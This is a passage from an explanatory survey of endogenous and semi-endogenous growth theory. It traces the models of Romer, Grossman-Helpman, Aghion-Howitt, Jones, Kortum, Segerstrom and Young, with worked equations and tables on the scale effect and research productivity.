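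Eventually population cannot keep up with technology. World population growth never exceeded 2.3 percent a year, so with land's share at one-third, technology growth of about 0.8 percent a year is enough to keep income per person from falling. Once technology grows faster than that, income rises steadily, fertility falls, and population growth slows. The slowdown raises income further because fewer people share the land than otherwise would. In the model, population growth therefore accelerates for thousands of years, peaks, and then declines without famine or overcrowding, which is broadly what happened.

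Falling fertility ends the acceleration of population, but whether it also ends the acceleration of technology depends on φ. If φ is 1, technology keeps accelerating as long as population grows, even if that growth slows. World population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, so in that case technology should have been improving more than three times as fast in 1990 as in 1900. If φ is below 1, growth can settle at a steady rate, with income per person growing at (λ/(1 − φ) − ν) × n. With Kremer's values of φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5, and population growth n of 1 percent, income per person grows about 1.7 percent a year. This is close to the actual American rate, though Kremer had used modern technology growth to set those values.

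Kremer left open the possibility that φ was 1. He suggested that the steadiness of productivity growth since the war might be temporary or might reflect the difficulty of measuring technology. He had good reason to be cautious, because most research-based growth models in use in 1993 assumed that φ was exactly 1.

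## 1986 to 1992: the first research-based growth models and their scale effect

Between 1986 and 1992, economists published the models that set φ equal to 1. They were less interested in ancient populations than in explaining why income per person keeps rising in modern economies. The standard theory of the time simply assumed that it does.

### What Solow's model left out

The standard theory was a model that Robert Solow published in 1956, in which people save a constant fraction of output and invest it in machines and buildings. More capital makes each worker more productive, but each addition raises output by less than the one before, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to their number. Eventually saving is just enough to replace old machines and equip new workers, and income per person stops growing. A higher saving rate only postpones this. If capital's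 share of income is one-third, doubling the saving rate eventually raises income per person by 41 percent, and then growth stops again.

Solow avoided this result by adding technology that makes labour more productive at a constant rate. Grossman and Helpman (1993) explain in *Endogenous Innovation in the Theory of Growth* that better technology keeps new investment profitable, so capital and income can both grow forever. But the economist sets the long-run growth rate in advance, so nothing that firms, researchers or governments do in the model can change it.

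Solow's model also had trouble explaining differences between countries. Paul Romer's *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (1994) gives an example. In 1960, output per worker in the Philippines was about a tenth of the American level. If both countries had the same technology, Filipino workers must have had very little capital, and additional machines should have been extremely productive there. Romer calculates that the United States would have needed a saving rate about 30 times higher than the Philippines to grow as fast. The American investment rate was at most twice as high, so the model implied that the Philippines should have grown much faster. Yet on average, poor countries were not growing faster than rich ones.

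In 1992, however, Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil showed that counting education as a second kind of capital reduces the factor of 30 to about three, which roughly matches the data. Grossman and Helpman replied that this calculation assumes equally fast technological progress in 98 countries, including Japan and Chad. Even a model that correctly predicts how fast countries catch up does not explain what advances the technological frontier.

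### Rising growth in the leading economies

Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, cited the acceleration of growth as a reason for a new theory. He used Angus Maddison's estimates and looked only at the country with the highest productivity in each period, to separate progress at the frontier from imitation.

| Leading country | Period | Growth of GDP per hour worked (percent a year) |
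|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07 |
| United Kingdom | 1785–1820 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1820–1890 | 1.4 |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3 |

In Solow's model, growth at the frontier can rise like this only if the unexplained rate of technological progress happens to rise too.

The table shows that growth accelerated over three centuries, but not whether it was still accelerating. Romer also compared growth in different decades within countries. In the American data from 1800 onward, the later of two randomly chosen decades had the higher growth rate 68 percent of the time, and the upward trend was statistically significant. From 1870 onward the figure was 56 percent, which could easily be chance. Romer remarked that studies using data from 1870 onward therefore tend to emphasise how constant American growth has been. Five of the eleven countries he examined had a significant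 upward trend at the 5 percent level.

In Romer's 1986 model, firms invest in knowledge, some of which spreads to other firms. Additional knowledge becomes more valuable as the stock grows, whereas additional machines in Solow's model become less valuable. Growth can therefore speed up even with a constant population. Unlike Romer's later model, however, this one limits how fast knowledge can grow, because it assumes that research has diminishing returns.

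### How monopoly profits pay for research

The 1986 model kept the usual assumption of perfect competition, in which firms cannot influence prices. Romer came to think this assumption was inconsistent with deliberate research. His example is a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make it. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more drive, revenue covers the workers' wages and the interest on the factory, but not the cost of the design. No firm would pay for the design unless it could charge more than the cost of making one more drive.

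Romer built a model around this observation in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). The model has three sectors. Researchers produce designs for new types of machine, manufacturers buy the designs and make the machines, and other firms rent the machines to produce final goods. The stock of ideas, A, is the number of designs.

New types of machine raise output because each type has diminishing returns of its own. A firm with many trucks gains more from its first computer than from another truck. If firms use x machines of each of A types, and skilled and unskilled workers are lumped together as L, output is

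Y = L^(1−α) × A × x^α

The total number of machines, K, is A × x. Substituting K/A for x gives

Y = A^(1−α) × K^α × L^(1−α)

This is the production function introduced earlier, with σ equal to 1 − α. With capital's share at one-third, spreading the same total capital over twice as many types of machine raises output by 59 percent. The higher output leads to more investment, and output has doubled once capital has doubled. In the long run, output per person therefore grows at the same rate as A.

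The owner of a machine design has a permanent patent and is the machine's only supplier. The owner charges the cost of supplying the machine divided by α, or three times the cost if α is one-third. Manufacturers bid up the price of a new design until it equals the present value of the design's future profits. A design that earns $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million at an interest rate of 5 percent and $10 million at 10 percent. Lower interest rates therefore encourage research and speed up growth.

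A patent covers only one of the two uses of a design. If someone patents a widget, nobody else may make widgets, but another inventor can study the patent and learn something that helps in designing a "wodget". Romer assumed that all researchers can use all existing knowledge in this way, and that each one's output of designs is proportional to it:

dA/dt = δ × R × A

This is the idea production function with λ and φ both equal to 1. A researcher with access to twice as many designs produces twice as many new ones, so each researcher adds the same percentage to the stock of designs every year.

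Because φ is 1, people have no reason to leave research as knowledge accumulates. More types of machine raise manufacturing wages in proportion to A, but the number of designs each researcher produces also rises in proportion to A. The two jobs stay equally attractive, so the share of people in research stays constant, and so does the growth rate. But that rate now depends on decisions within the economy, and a subsidy for hiring researchers raises it permanently. Romer thought such a subsidy was justified because inventors receive nothing for helping later inventors and capture only part of what their machines are worth to users.

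### Growth through better products

New machines in Romer's model never make old ones obsolete, which he acknowledged was unrealistic. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built their model around obsolescence. According to VoxEU (2025), they submitted it to the journal *Econometrica* in 1987, five years before it appeared, and expressed the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction mathematically. A firm that invents a better product takes the market from the previous leader and earns monopoly profits until another firm does the same to it. Growth continues even though innovators know they will eventually be displaced.

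In Aghion and Howitt's version, one successful invention improves every product in the economy at once. The inventor would then monopolise all industries, so Aghion and Howitt assumed that antitrust law forces it to license its patents. Grossman and Helpman's *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989, published as an article in 1991) gave each product its own series of possible improvements, such as the one from gramophones to phonographs to compact disc players. Firms in each industry compete to make the next improvement. The outcome in each industry is uncertain, but with many products the ups and downs average out and the economy grows smoothly.

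Suppose each step up the ladder multiplies a product's quality by q. A firm one step ahead of its rivals can charge q times its production cost without losing customers. Let L be the labour force, a the number of researchers needed to improve every product once a year on average, and ρ (rho) the rate at which households discount the future. Firms do research until the expected profit only just covers the cost, which gives

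improvements per product per year = (1 − 1/q) × L/a − ρ/q

The growth rate is this number multiplied by the natural logarithm of q.

For example, suppose each step raises quality by 25 percent, ρ is 5 percent and L/a is 0.648. The average product then improves about once every eleven years, 14 percent of workers do research, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year. If the labour force doubles, products improve about every four and a half years, the research share rises to 17 percent, and growth rises to 4.9 percent. Growth more than doubles because a larger market also makes research more profitable. Romer's model has the same property.

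The quality ladder also assumes that φ is 1, though less visibly. Each step multiplies quality by the same factor and takes the same expected amount of research, however high the product has already climbed. With R researchers, there are R/a improvements per product per year, and quality grows at the rate ((ln q)/a) × R. This is Romer's equation with δ equal to (ln q)/a. Grossman and Helpman showed that a model with new varieties, like Romer's, and one with better products lead to equations of the same form.

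The two approaches differ mainly in what they imply for policy. In Grossman and Helpman's simple variety model, the market always does too little research. When research instead improves existing products, the market can do too much, because part of an innovator's profit is taken from the firm it replaces and is no gain to society. They found that this happens when each improvement is very small or very large.

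### The strong scale effect over a century

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces all these models to a few lines. Let s be the share of the population that does research, so that R = s × L, treating everyone as a worker. Dividing Romer's equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ × R. If income per person grows at the same rate as knowledge, as it does in Romer's model, then

growth of income per person = δ × s × L

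Doubling the population while the research share stays the same therefore doubles the growth rate permanently, which is the strong scale effect. Doubling the research share would have the same result, because growth in the equation depends on the number of researchers, whether they were added by a subsidy or by a larger population. One of the main attractions of these models was that research policy could permanently affect growth, but in this form they could not have that property without the scale effect.

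If the population grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of income also rises at rate n. Starting from a growth rate g₀, after t years it is

g₀ × e^(nt)

Adding up growth over time gives the level of income relative to its starting value:

exp[(g₀/n) × (e^(nt) − 1)]

The table shows the result when g₀ is 2 percent and n is 1 percent, with a constant research share. The last column gives income if the population stays constant and growth remains at 2 percent.

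| Year | Growth rate with growing population | Income with growing population (start = 1) | Income with constant population (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 3.3% | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 5.4% | 31 | 7.4 |
| 150 | 9.0% | 1,057 | 20 |
| 200 | 14.8% | about 354,000 | 55 |

After a century, income has risen about 31-fold instead of 7.4-fold. It doubles every 35 years at first, every 13 years after a century and every five years after two centuries. The difference would be easy to see even in the first fifty years, because the growth rate would already have risen by almost two-thirds.

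Growth in this example accelerates without limit, but output never becomes infinite in finite time. In Kremer's simple model, which has the same research equation, it does, because better technology makes the Malthusian population grow faster. Here the population grows by 1 percent a year however rich people become, so better technology does not speed up population growth.

The strong scale effect does not require nonrival ideas. Jones shows this in his 2019 essay with a model in which knowledge is rival, like a machine, but grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. In that model, a larger population still raises the growth rate permanently.

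### Why Romer set φ to 1 and kept the population constant

Romer wrote that unlimited growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". It depended on researchers' productivity rising in proportion to existing knowledge. If productivity rose more slowly than that, manufacturing wages would outgrow research wages, people would move out of research, and growth would slow. Whether research opportunities were running out was an empirical question that he thought theory could not answer.

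He said he chose φ = 1 anyway because it made the mathematics much easier and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He also thought assumptions about a distant future with vastly more knowledge hardly mattered for his main question, which was what determines the growth rate.

The last reason is sound if φ is just below 1, but not if φ is 0.5, because growth then slows noticeably within decades. The claim about recent history is also weaker than it looks, because steady growth shows that opportunities are not diminishing only if the number of researchers is steady too. Romer observed that both the total stock of human capital and the fraction of it in research were higher than they had ever been. He took this as support for his model, because growth was also faster than in earlier centuries. Jones later used the twentieth-century figures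 as the main evidence against the model.

Keeping the labour force constant hid the problem. Romer fixed both the labour force and the total amount of human capital so that he could look for a balanced growth path and solve the model with simple algebra. If the population is constant and people live for a limited time, total years of education cannot grow at a constant rate forever. Romer knew that labour and human capital had both increased historically and said that a more complicated analysis could allow for this, but he expected human capital to approach an upper limit eventually. His model matches the steady modern American record when the number of researchers is fixed, and predicts acceleration only when the population grows.

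### Large, poor populations and the case for trade

The formula seems to imply that China and India should have grown faster than everyone else. Romer answered that growth depends on the amount of human capital, meaning education and training, not the number of people. In his full model, which treats skilled and unskilled workers separately, only skilled people do research. Additional unskilled workers make designs more profitable, because machine makers sell more, but they also make skilled workers more productive in manufacturing. The two effects on growth cancel exactly. Romer warned that this result depends on the equations he chose, and that with slightly different ones, more unskilled labour could raise or lower growth.

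In Romer's model, an economy also needs a minimum amount of human capital to grow. Below that, the gains from research are too small and too distant to justify taking skilled people away from production, so nobody does research and the economy stagnates. He suggested that this might help explain why income per person had hardly grown in some countries.

A large but poor country could still benefit from the scale effect by trading. Romer compared two identical economies that are cut off from each other with the same two economies fully integrated. Integration doubles the human capital in the formula, so both grow faster forever, whereas in ordinary trade theory opening the borders raises the level of income only once. In Romer's model, a country like India would gain more from joining a world with many skilled people than from having a huge market of its own. This made the scale effect attractive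 at first. It also seemed to fit the facts, since growth appeared to be related to countries' openness to trade but not to their population.

As further evidence, Romer cited Kenneth Sokoloff's work on American patents in the early nineteenth century. Counties with access to navigable water had more patents per person than others, and patenting rose sharply after a new canal or a dredged river connected a county to larger markets. This is good evidence that larger markets encourage invention, but it does not show that they raise growth permanently, because a weak scale effect would also produce a burst of patents after a canal opened.

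Grossman and Helpman were more cautious about trade. They agreed that it can give researchers access to more knowledge, spare them from reinventing what others have found, and enlarge the market for new products. But a country with abundant natural resources and few skilled workers might specialise in farming or mining and do less research than it would without trade. A country that starts with little knowledge might also be unable to compete with foreign laboratories if knowledge does not cross borders easily. They added that such countries could still gain from trade by buying new products that others invent.

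By 1993 they also conceded that the simplest version of their model had the "counterfactual implication that larger economies always grow faster". Like Romer, they dealt with this by distinguishing between kinds of labour. In their 1989 paper, a larger supply of skilled workers speeds up growth if research uses them intensively, while a larger supply of unskilled workers can slow it down. A populous country therefore need not grow faster than a small one. But the distinction doesn't remove the prediction that growth accelerates over time, because the number of skilled people in the advanced economies was growing too. Kremer found the prediction that larger populations bring faster growth more persuasive when he applied it to the whole world in earlier history.

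### Earlier models without the strong scale effect

Economists had already built models that avoided the problem, and Jones lists those of Edmund Phelps (1966), William Nordhaus (1969) and Kenneth Judd (1985). In these models, long-run growth of income per person is proportional to the growth rate of the population, not to its size. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person therefore grows at a constant rate.

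Nordhaus's model came closest to Romer's. Inventors' monopoly profits from temporary patents paid for research, and the model produced steady exponential growth. Judd, like Romer, modelled innovation as the introduction of new products. According to Romer, the main differences were that Judd's new products were consumer goods instead of machines, and that research in Judd's model became more productive for reasons outside the model. In Romer's model, research became more productive because the stock of designs grew.

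In the 1980s the link to population growth looked like a defect. Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model of learning by doing, in which firms learn as they invest, had a similar link. In his 1986 paper, Romer called the model's implication that faster population growth means faster income growth "empirically questionable". Such models also implied that income per person would stop growing if the population did. Romer set φ equal to 1, which allowed growth to continue with a constant population and policy to influence it.

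Economists had also largely forgotten the older work. Jones reports that by January 2019 Nordhaus's paper had 297 citations on Google Scholar, while Romer's work had more than 80,000. He could not say why the research of the 1960s had led to so little.

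## 1995: the evidence against the scale effect, and Jones's semi-endogenous model

By the early 1990s economists had several models in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and most of them held that number constant. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what these models imply if the number rises as it did in the twentieth century. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) compared the models with the data and rejected them. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) modified Romer's model to fit the evidence. The modified model still explains growth by research, but in it research policy cannot raise the growth rate permanently.

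### A forecast from 1929

Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 onward and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Income per person grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year from 1929 to 1987. From 1950 to 1987, a period that largely leaves out the effects of the Depression and the war, it grew by 1.91 percent a year.

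These averages are imprecise because growth varies a lot from year to year. The difference between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is about 0.1 percentage points, but Jones's 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9. The data therefore cannot rule out a moderate acceleration.

The record of fourteen other rich countries is more mixed. Six (Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) grew significantly faster after 1950 than between 1900 and 1929. All except Australia had suffered badly in the Second World War, and Jones suggests that rebuilding was unusually productive because so much capital had been lost. Growth in Japan, Germany, Italy and Austria slowed significantly between 1950 and 1988, which fits postwar recovery better than a permanent acceleration.

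From the American record Jones derived a general test. If a theory implies that some variable permanently affects growth, then either that variable has shown no large lasting change, or other variables have offset its effect. He first applied the test to "AK" models, in which capital, defined broadly enough to include skills, has no diminishing returns, so a permanently higher investment rate means permanently higher growth. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from 4–5 percent of GDP to 7–8 percent in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and from 3.4 to 9.8 percent in Japan, but growth did not rise. Jones estimated that a permanent increase in the investment rate affects growth for eight to ten years at most, and that an increase of one percentage point eventually raises output per person by only about 1 percent.

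### Five times as many researchers

The research-based models do much worse on the same test, because research grew far more than investment did. According to Jones, the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Total factor productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany over the period for which he had data, and it fell in France and Japan.

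In Romer's equation, the growth rate is δ × R, so five times as many researchers should mean five times as much growth. Suppose growth was 2 percent in 1950 and the number of researchers then rose fivefold over 38 years at an even pace, or 4.2 percent a year. Growth should have reached 10 percent by 1988, and income per person should have multiplied by

exp[(0.02/0.0424) × (5 − 1)] = 6.6

At a steady 2 percent it multiplies by about 2.1, close to the actual increase. The model's growth rate averages 5 percent over the 38 years, more than three points above the American average for 1880 to 1929. That is well outside Jones's confidence interval, so imprecise growth data cannot explain the model's error.

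Duplicated research could explain only part of the discrepancy. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, a fivefold increase in researchers multiplies predicted growth by only 2.2, but that still raises it from 2 percent to 4.5 percent.

The counts of researchers may also be a weakness, since they omit people who invent things without a research job. If such people were relatively more common in 1950, total research effort rose less than fivefold. But even if the share of people doing research had stayed constant, with λ equal to 1, world population growth should have roughly doubled the growth rate between 1950 and 1990.

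Jones also considered whether a single country is the right unit, since Americans use ideas from abroad. Counting France, Germany, Japan and the United States as one economy does not change the conclusion, because the number of researchers rose in all four. Jones later included the United Kingdom and put the total increase between 1950 and 1993 at more than eightfold, although he had to estimate the numbers outside the United States for the years before 1965.

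One could keep the original equation by assuming that δ happened to fall at the right speed to cancel the increase in researchers, but Jones called this "intellectually unpleasant". In his own model, a given number of researchers also contributes less to growth over time, but he attributes the decline to the accumulation of knowledge.

### Steady growth with φ below 1

Jones kept Romer's account of why firms do research and changed the idea production function so that φ is below 1. The growth rate of knowledge is then

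growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Growth is constant only if the numerator and the denominator rise at the same rate. The numerator grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the denominator at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. Therefore

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

For a while, researchers can multiply faster than the population because a growing share of people go into research. But the share cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the long run the number of researchers grows no faster than the population. Replacing its growth rate with n gives

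long-run growth rate of A = λn / (1 − φ)

and income per person grows σ times as fast. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces it, but its long-run rate depends on population growth and on exponents that describe how discovery and production work. Jones (2022) summarises the theory as a product of two numbers, the degree of increasing returns and the growth rate of research effort.

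Growth moves towards this rate from either side. If knowledge is growing faster than λn/(1 − φ), the denominator outgrows the numerator and growth slows; if it is growing more slowly, the opposite happens. Unlike Romer's model, this one does not require φ to have an exact value. With λ equal to 1 and population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth is 2 percent if φ is 0.5, 1 percent if φ is 0, and 0.5 percent if φ is −1.

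As φ approaches 1, however, the long-run growth rate rises steeply, reaching 20 percent a year at 0.95. A value just below 1 therefore avoids endless acceleration in theory but does not explain twentieth-century growth. The table repeats the calculation for 1950 to 1988, with a fivefold increase in researchers, initial growth of 2 percent and λ equal to 1.

| φ | Growth rate after 38 years | Knowledge after 38 years (start = 1) |
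|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 9.1% | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 3.8 |
| 0 | 3.5% | 2.9 |
| −1 | 2.1% | 2.2 |

Jones wrote in 2004 that the evidence does not necessarily rule out a φ of 0.95. With these numbers, 0.95 fits almost as badly as 1 unless researchers duplicated most of each other's work. Steady growth requires a φ of about −1. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the official counts are accurate and that income and knowledge grow at the same rate. Economists later estimated φ from much better data.

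If φ is about −1, economic growth of 2 percent lasts only as long as the number of researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. No population grows that fast for long, so steady economic growth since 1950 would have depended on the rising share of people in research. Jones accepts that population growth accounts for much less than all of American economic growth over the past 75 years, even though in his theory it accounts for all growth in the long run.

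A strongly negative φ might also make growth uneven. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, study a version of Jones's model in which some knowledge becomes obsolete each period and research requires spending as well as people. If existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough, an economy that gets ahead of its long-run path may discover too little to replace what becomes obsolete. Its stock of knowledge then falls, discovery gets easier, and the economy overshoots again. Le Van and colleagues describe the values that produce their complex cycles as a theoretical stress test, not estimates for a real economy. With more moderate values, their model settles into growth that depends on the population, as Jones's does.

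### Why research subsidies change levels but not long-run growth

On the long-run path, the equation for the growth of knowledge can be solved for its level:

A = [δ × R^λ × (1 − φ)/(λn)]^(1/(1−φ))

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the level of knowledge by 2^(λ/(1−φ)). If λ is 1, that is a factor of 4 when φ is 0.5, 2 when φ is 0, and 1.4 when φ is −1. The effect is the same whether the extra researchers come from a larger population or a larger share of the same population. A larger population therefore still raises the level of knowledge, which is the weak scale effect, and research policy can raise it by increasing the share of people who do research.

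A subsidy that doubles the share of people in research doubles the number of researchers once. Afterwards their number grows at the same rate as the population again, so long-run growth is unchanged. To keep growth higher, the government would have to keep raising the share forever, which is impossible.

The temporary effect can nevertheless last for generations. In the earlier example with φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and n = 1 percent, doubling the number of researchers raised growth from 2 to 4 percent at once. After t years it is

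growth rate = 2% / (1 − 0.5 × e^(−0.01t))

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of knowledge | Knowledge relative to no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 1.20 |
| 25 | 3.3% | 1.49 |
| 50 | 2.9% | 1.94 |
| 69 | 2.7% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 2.66 |
| 200 | 2.1% | 3.48 |
| Long run | 2.0% | 4 |

The adjustment is slow because population growth is slow. The exponential term shrinks at rate λn, so here it takes 69 years to halve, whatever the value of φ. Growth is by then still a third higher than it would have been. In Romer's model with a constant population, the same doubling would leave knowledge 1.65 times higher after 25 years and 7.4 times higher after a century. The two theories differ greatly over a century, but the difference would be hard to detect within the lifetime of most policies.

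The researchers must come from other work, so output falls at first. If their share rises from 1 to 2 percent of workers, output drops by about 1 percent. If income grows as fast as knowledge, faster growth makes up the loss in about six months. The result that policy cannot change long-run growth is therefore not an argument against subsidising research. Jones thought that result might be needed to fit the data, since nothing that happened in the United States over a century seemed to have affected growth permanently.

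The result has exceptions. If people choose how many children to have, policy can affect population growth and, through it, income growth. Jones points out that a research subsidy could draw people into research and lead them to have fewer children, which would lower long-run growth even if the subsidy made people better off. In a 1997 model by Guido Cozzi, researchers can choose between directions that help later research to different degrees, and a policy that steers them towards the more helpful directions can raise long-run growth.

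Evidence for the surviving weak scale effect is harder to find in comparisons between countries, because small countries use ideas from large ones. Jones regards a 2002 study by Francisco Alcalá and Antonio Ciccone, which controls for trade and the quality of institutions, as probably the best attempt. It finds that a 10 percent larger workforce goes with about 2 percent higher output per worker in the long run, with a fairly large margin of error. An earlier study by Robert Hall and Jones found an effect only a quarter as large, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Neither study tests the theory directly, because if ideas spread everywhere at once, a country's own size would not affect its income, even if the size of the world's population had a large effect.

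### Why discovery might get harder

Jones's equation allows φ to be below 1 but does not explain why it should be. Samuel Kortum offered an explanation that also accounted for why Americans were obtaining about as many patents each year as before, even though research employment had soared. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, cites evidence that domestic patent applications in the United States had shown little trend since the 1920s. Patents granted to residents of France, Germany and the United Kingdom also showed no trend between 1952 and 1990.

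In his model, researchers search for better ways of making a product by drawing techniques at random from a fixed set of possibilities. A new technique is useful, and patentable, only if it is better than all the earlier ones. After 100 draws, the next has about a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and after 1,000 draws, about 1 in 1,000. A team that makes ten draws a year therefore finds improvements at a rate of about one per decade after ten years, and about one per century after 100 years.

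If the number of researchers grows, improvements can continue at a steady rate. Suppose the number of draws per year rises by 4 percent annually. The total number of past draws eventually grows at the same rate, so each year's new draws equal about 4 percent of all earlier ones. Each product then has about a 4 percent chance of improvement every year, and the number of patents per year stays constant even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

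A constant flow of patents produces steady productivity growth only if each patent raises quality by the same percentage on average. Kortum proved that this requires the quality of techniques to follow a Pareto distribution, in which techniques twice as good are always rarer by the same factor. If that factor is four, for example, the quality of the best technique found so far is proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so research that grows by 4 percent a year raises quality by 2 percent a year. This is the idea production function with λ equal to 1 and φ equal to −1. More generally, if the factor is 2^k, φ is 1 − k, which is always below 1 because earlier successes raise the standard that a new technique has to beat.

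In Kortum's model, firms keep paying for research even though it succeeds less and less often. Because the economy is growing, the owner of a better technique can use it to make and sell more goods, so the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding a technique to patent. If neither the population nor its skills grow, the value of a patent no longer keeps up with that cost, people eventually give up research, and productivity stops rising.

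The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), aims to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant while American research employment rose sixfold in four decades. The model matches these trends but has trouble matching their size. In the 1994 version, Kortum found that if he chose parameters to match the growth of research and productivity, the model predicted too much research spending. If he chose them to match other economists' estimates of how research affects productivity, predicted spending was about right, but industrial research explained only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

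The patent counts could also be misleading, because firms might have been patenting a smaller fraction of their inventions. Kortum had concluded in an earlier paper, using a different model, that this must be part of the explanation. Surveys of research managers did not support it, and he left the question open. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) showed that the Pareto assumption was less essential than it had seemed. Exponential growth is also possible with distributions in which very good techniques are much rarer, provided that researchers combine existing ideas and the number of combinations they try grows fast enough.

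Paul Segerstrom's *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) modifies Grossman and Helpman's quality-ladder model to explain the same trends in research, patents and growth. In the original model, every step up the ladder takes the same expected amount of research. The main change, according to Li's (1998) comment on the paper, is that research becomes progressively more difficult.

Suppose that each step raises quality by 25 percent, as in the earlier example, but also makes the next step 12 percent harder. With a fixed number of researchers, steps become less frequent over time. If the research force grows by 1 percent a year, the average product can keep improving about once every eleven years, and quality grows by 2 percent a year. This corresponds to a φ of 0.5. Improvements arrive at a constant rate, so the number of patents per year is again constant while research employment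 rises.

Kortum and Segerstrom both treat an idea as a percentage improvement. In Romer's model, A is a count of designs, so steady growth requires the number of new designs per year to grow exponentially, which the patent record did not show. Kortum's and Segerstrom's models explain that record better, but the rising number of researchers per patent led to these models, so it is not independent evidence that discovery gets harder.

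### Growth that depends on population growth

Many economists disliked the conclusion that growth in living standards ultimately depends on population growth. It had already appeared in the 1960s, when Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". Edmund Phelps, whose 1966 model also implied it, came to believe it. In 1968 he wrote that he would not halve the world's past population "for fear of losing Mozart in the process".

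Jones's theory, like Kremer's, applies to the whole area that shares ideas, not to each country separately. This answers the objection that many African countries have fast population growth and slow income growth, and that in statistical comparisons of countries, faster population growth generally goes with lower income. Jones adds that within a country, faster population growth means that investment has to equip more new workers, which lowers the capital each one has. This happens in both Jones's model and Solow's, so the pattern is compatible with both. The answer is sound, but it leaves very little to test the theory on, because the world as a whole is only one case.

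The model explains how research leads to growth, but a deeper objection is that it takes a constant rate of population growth as given, much as Solow had taken technological progress as given.

Jones answered that every model of steady exponential growth needs some quantity that grows in proportion to itself. Solow assumed this for technology, and Romer assumed it for ideas by setting φ to 1. If the quantity grows even slightly less or more than proportionally, growth eventually fades or explodes. Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, proposed population as the quantity most likely to grow proportionally, because people "reproduce in proportion to their number".

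His 2004 survey compares the candidates by doubling each quantity while holding people's behaviour fixed. Doubling an economy's machines does not double its output, and so does not double investment, because capital's share of income is only about a third. A person who studies ten hours a week probably does not learn twice as much in a week after becoming twice as skilled. Jones saw little intuition or evidence to suggest that doubling the stock of ideas exactly doubles the production of new ones. But twice as many people with the same birth and death rates do have twice as many children. In Jones's theory, population growth makes people richer only because ideas are nonrival and production therefore has increasing returns. *Population and Ideas* also makes fertility a choice within the model, so the model determines population growth rather than taking it as given.

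This is a good answer to the complaint that the model relies on an arbitrary assumption. Population growth is easier to justify than a φ of exactly 1, and the research equation can then have any φ below 1. But proportionality guarantees only that a given gap between birth and death rates produces exponential growth. Whether the gap stays positive is a separate question, as Jones acknowledged. This mattered because the growth rate of world population had been falling since the 1960s, and without population growth, income growth in the model fades towards zero. Jones later examined what would happen if the population shrank.

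Other economists looked for a model in which growth could continue without population growth and policy could still permanently affect the growth rate. Jones says they did so because his results departed so far from the spirit of the theory Romer had started. Their models, published from 1998 onward, let the number of product lines grow with the population, so that the number of researchers per line stays the same.

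## 1998 to 1999: removing the scale effect by multiplying product lines

In 1935 Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator and sociologist, pointed out that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many ways. James Watt, for example, designed a linkage to guide the piston rod of his steam engine, and in a 1901 book Gilfillan found 20 ways of doing the same job. Gilfillan also thought that a larger population should invent more, because it has more inventors and more people to use each invention. He was puzzled that the number of patents per person among Americans had stayed steady between 1883 and 1933, although their market and their technical training had both grown.

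In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) argued that total research can grow without any product improving faster if firms respond to a larger market by developing more kinds of product, and each kind needs its own research to keep improving.

Other economists developed the same idea at about the same time. In Peretto's *Technological Change and Population Growth* (1998), a larger population attracts more firms, each doing its own research, so population size affects productivity growth only temporarily. In Howitt's *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing* (1999), buyers divide their spending among more products as the population grows, which keeps the reward for any one innovation from rising. Economists often call these second-generation Schumpeterian models because they keep Schumpeter's idea that firms compete by innovating but remove the strong scale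 effect.

### How Young's model works

To sell a product in Young's model, a firm must hire researchers one period in advance. The number it needs is

research per product = f × e^(μq)

where f and μ (mu) are constants and q is the product's new quality divided by the best quality so far. If q is 1.2, the firm improves quality by 20 percent. The cost depends on the percentage improvement and not on how good products already are, which amounts to assuming that φ is 1. Any firm can build on existing knowledge, and every firm has to invest again each period, so firms look only one period ahead.

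Better quality brings more sales. Suppose 1 percent better quality raises a product's sales by η (eta) percent at the same price. Firms then improve quality until one more percent would raise research costs by the same percentage as sales, which happens when

q = η/μ

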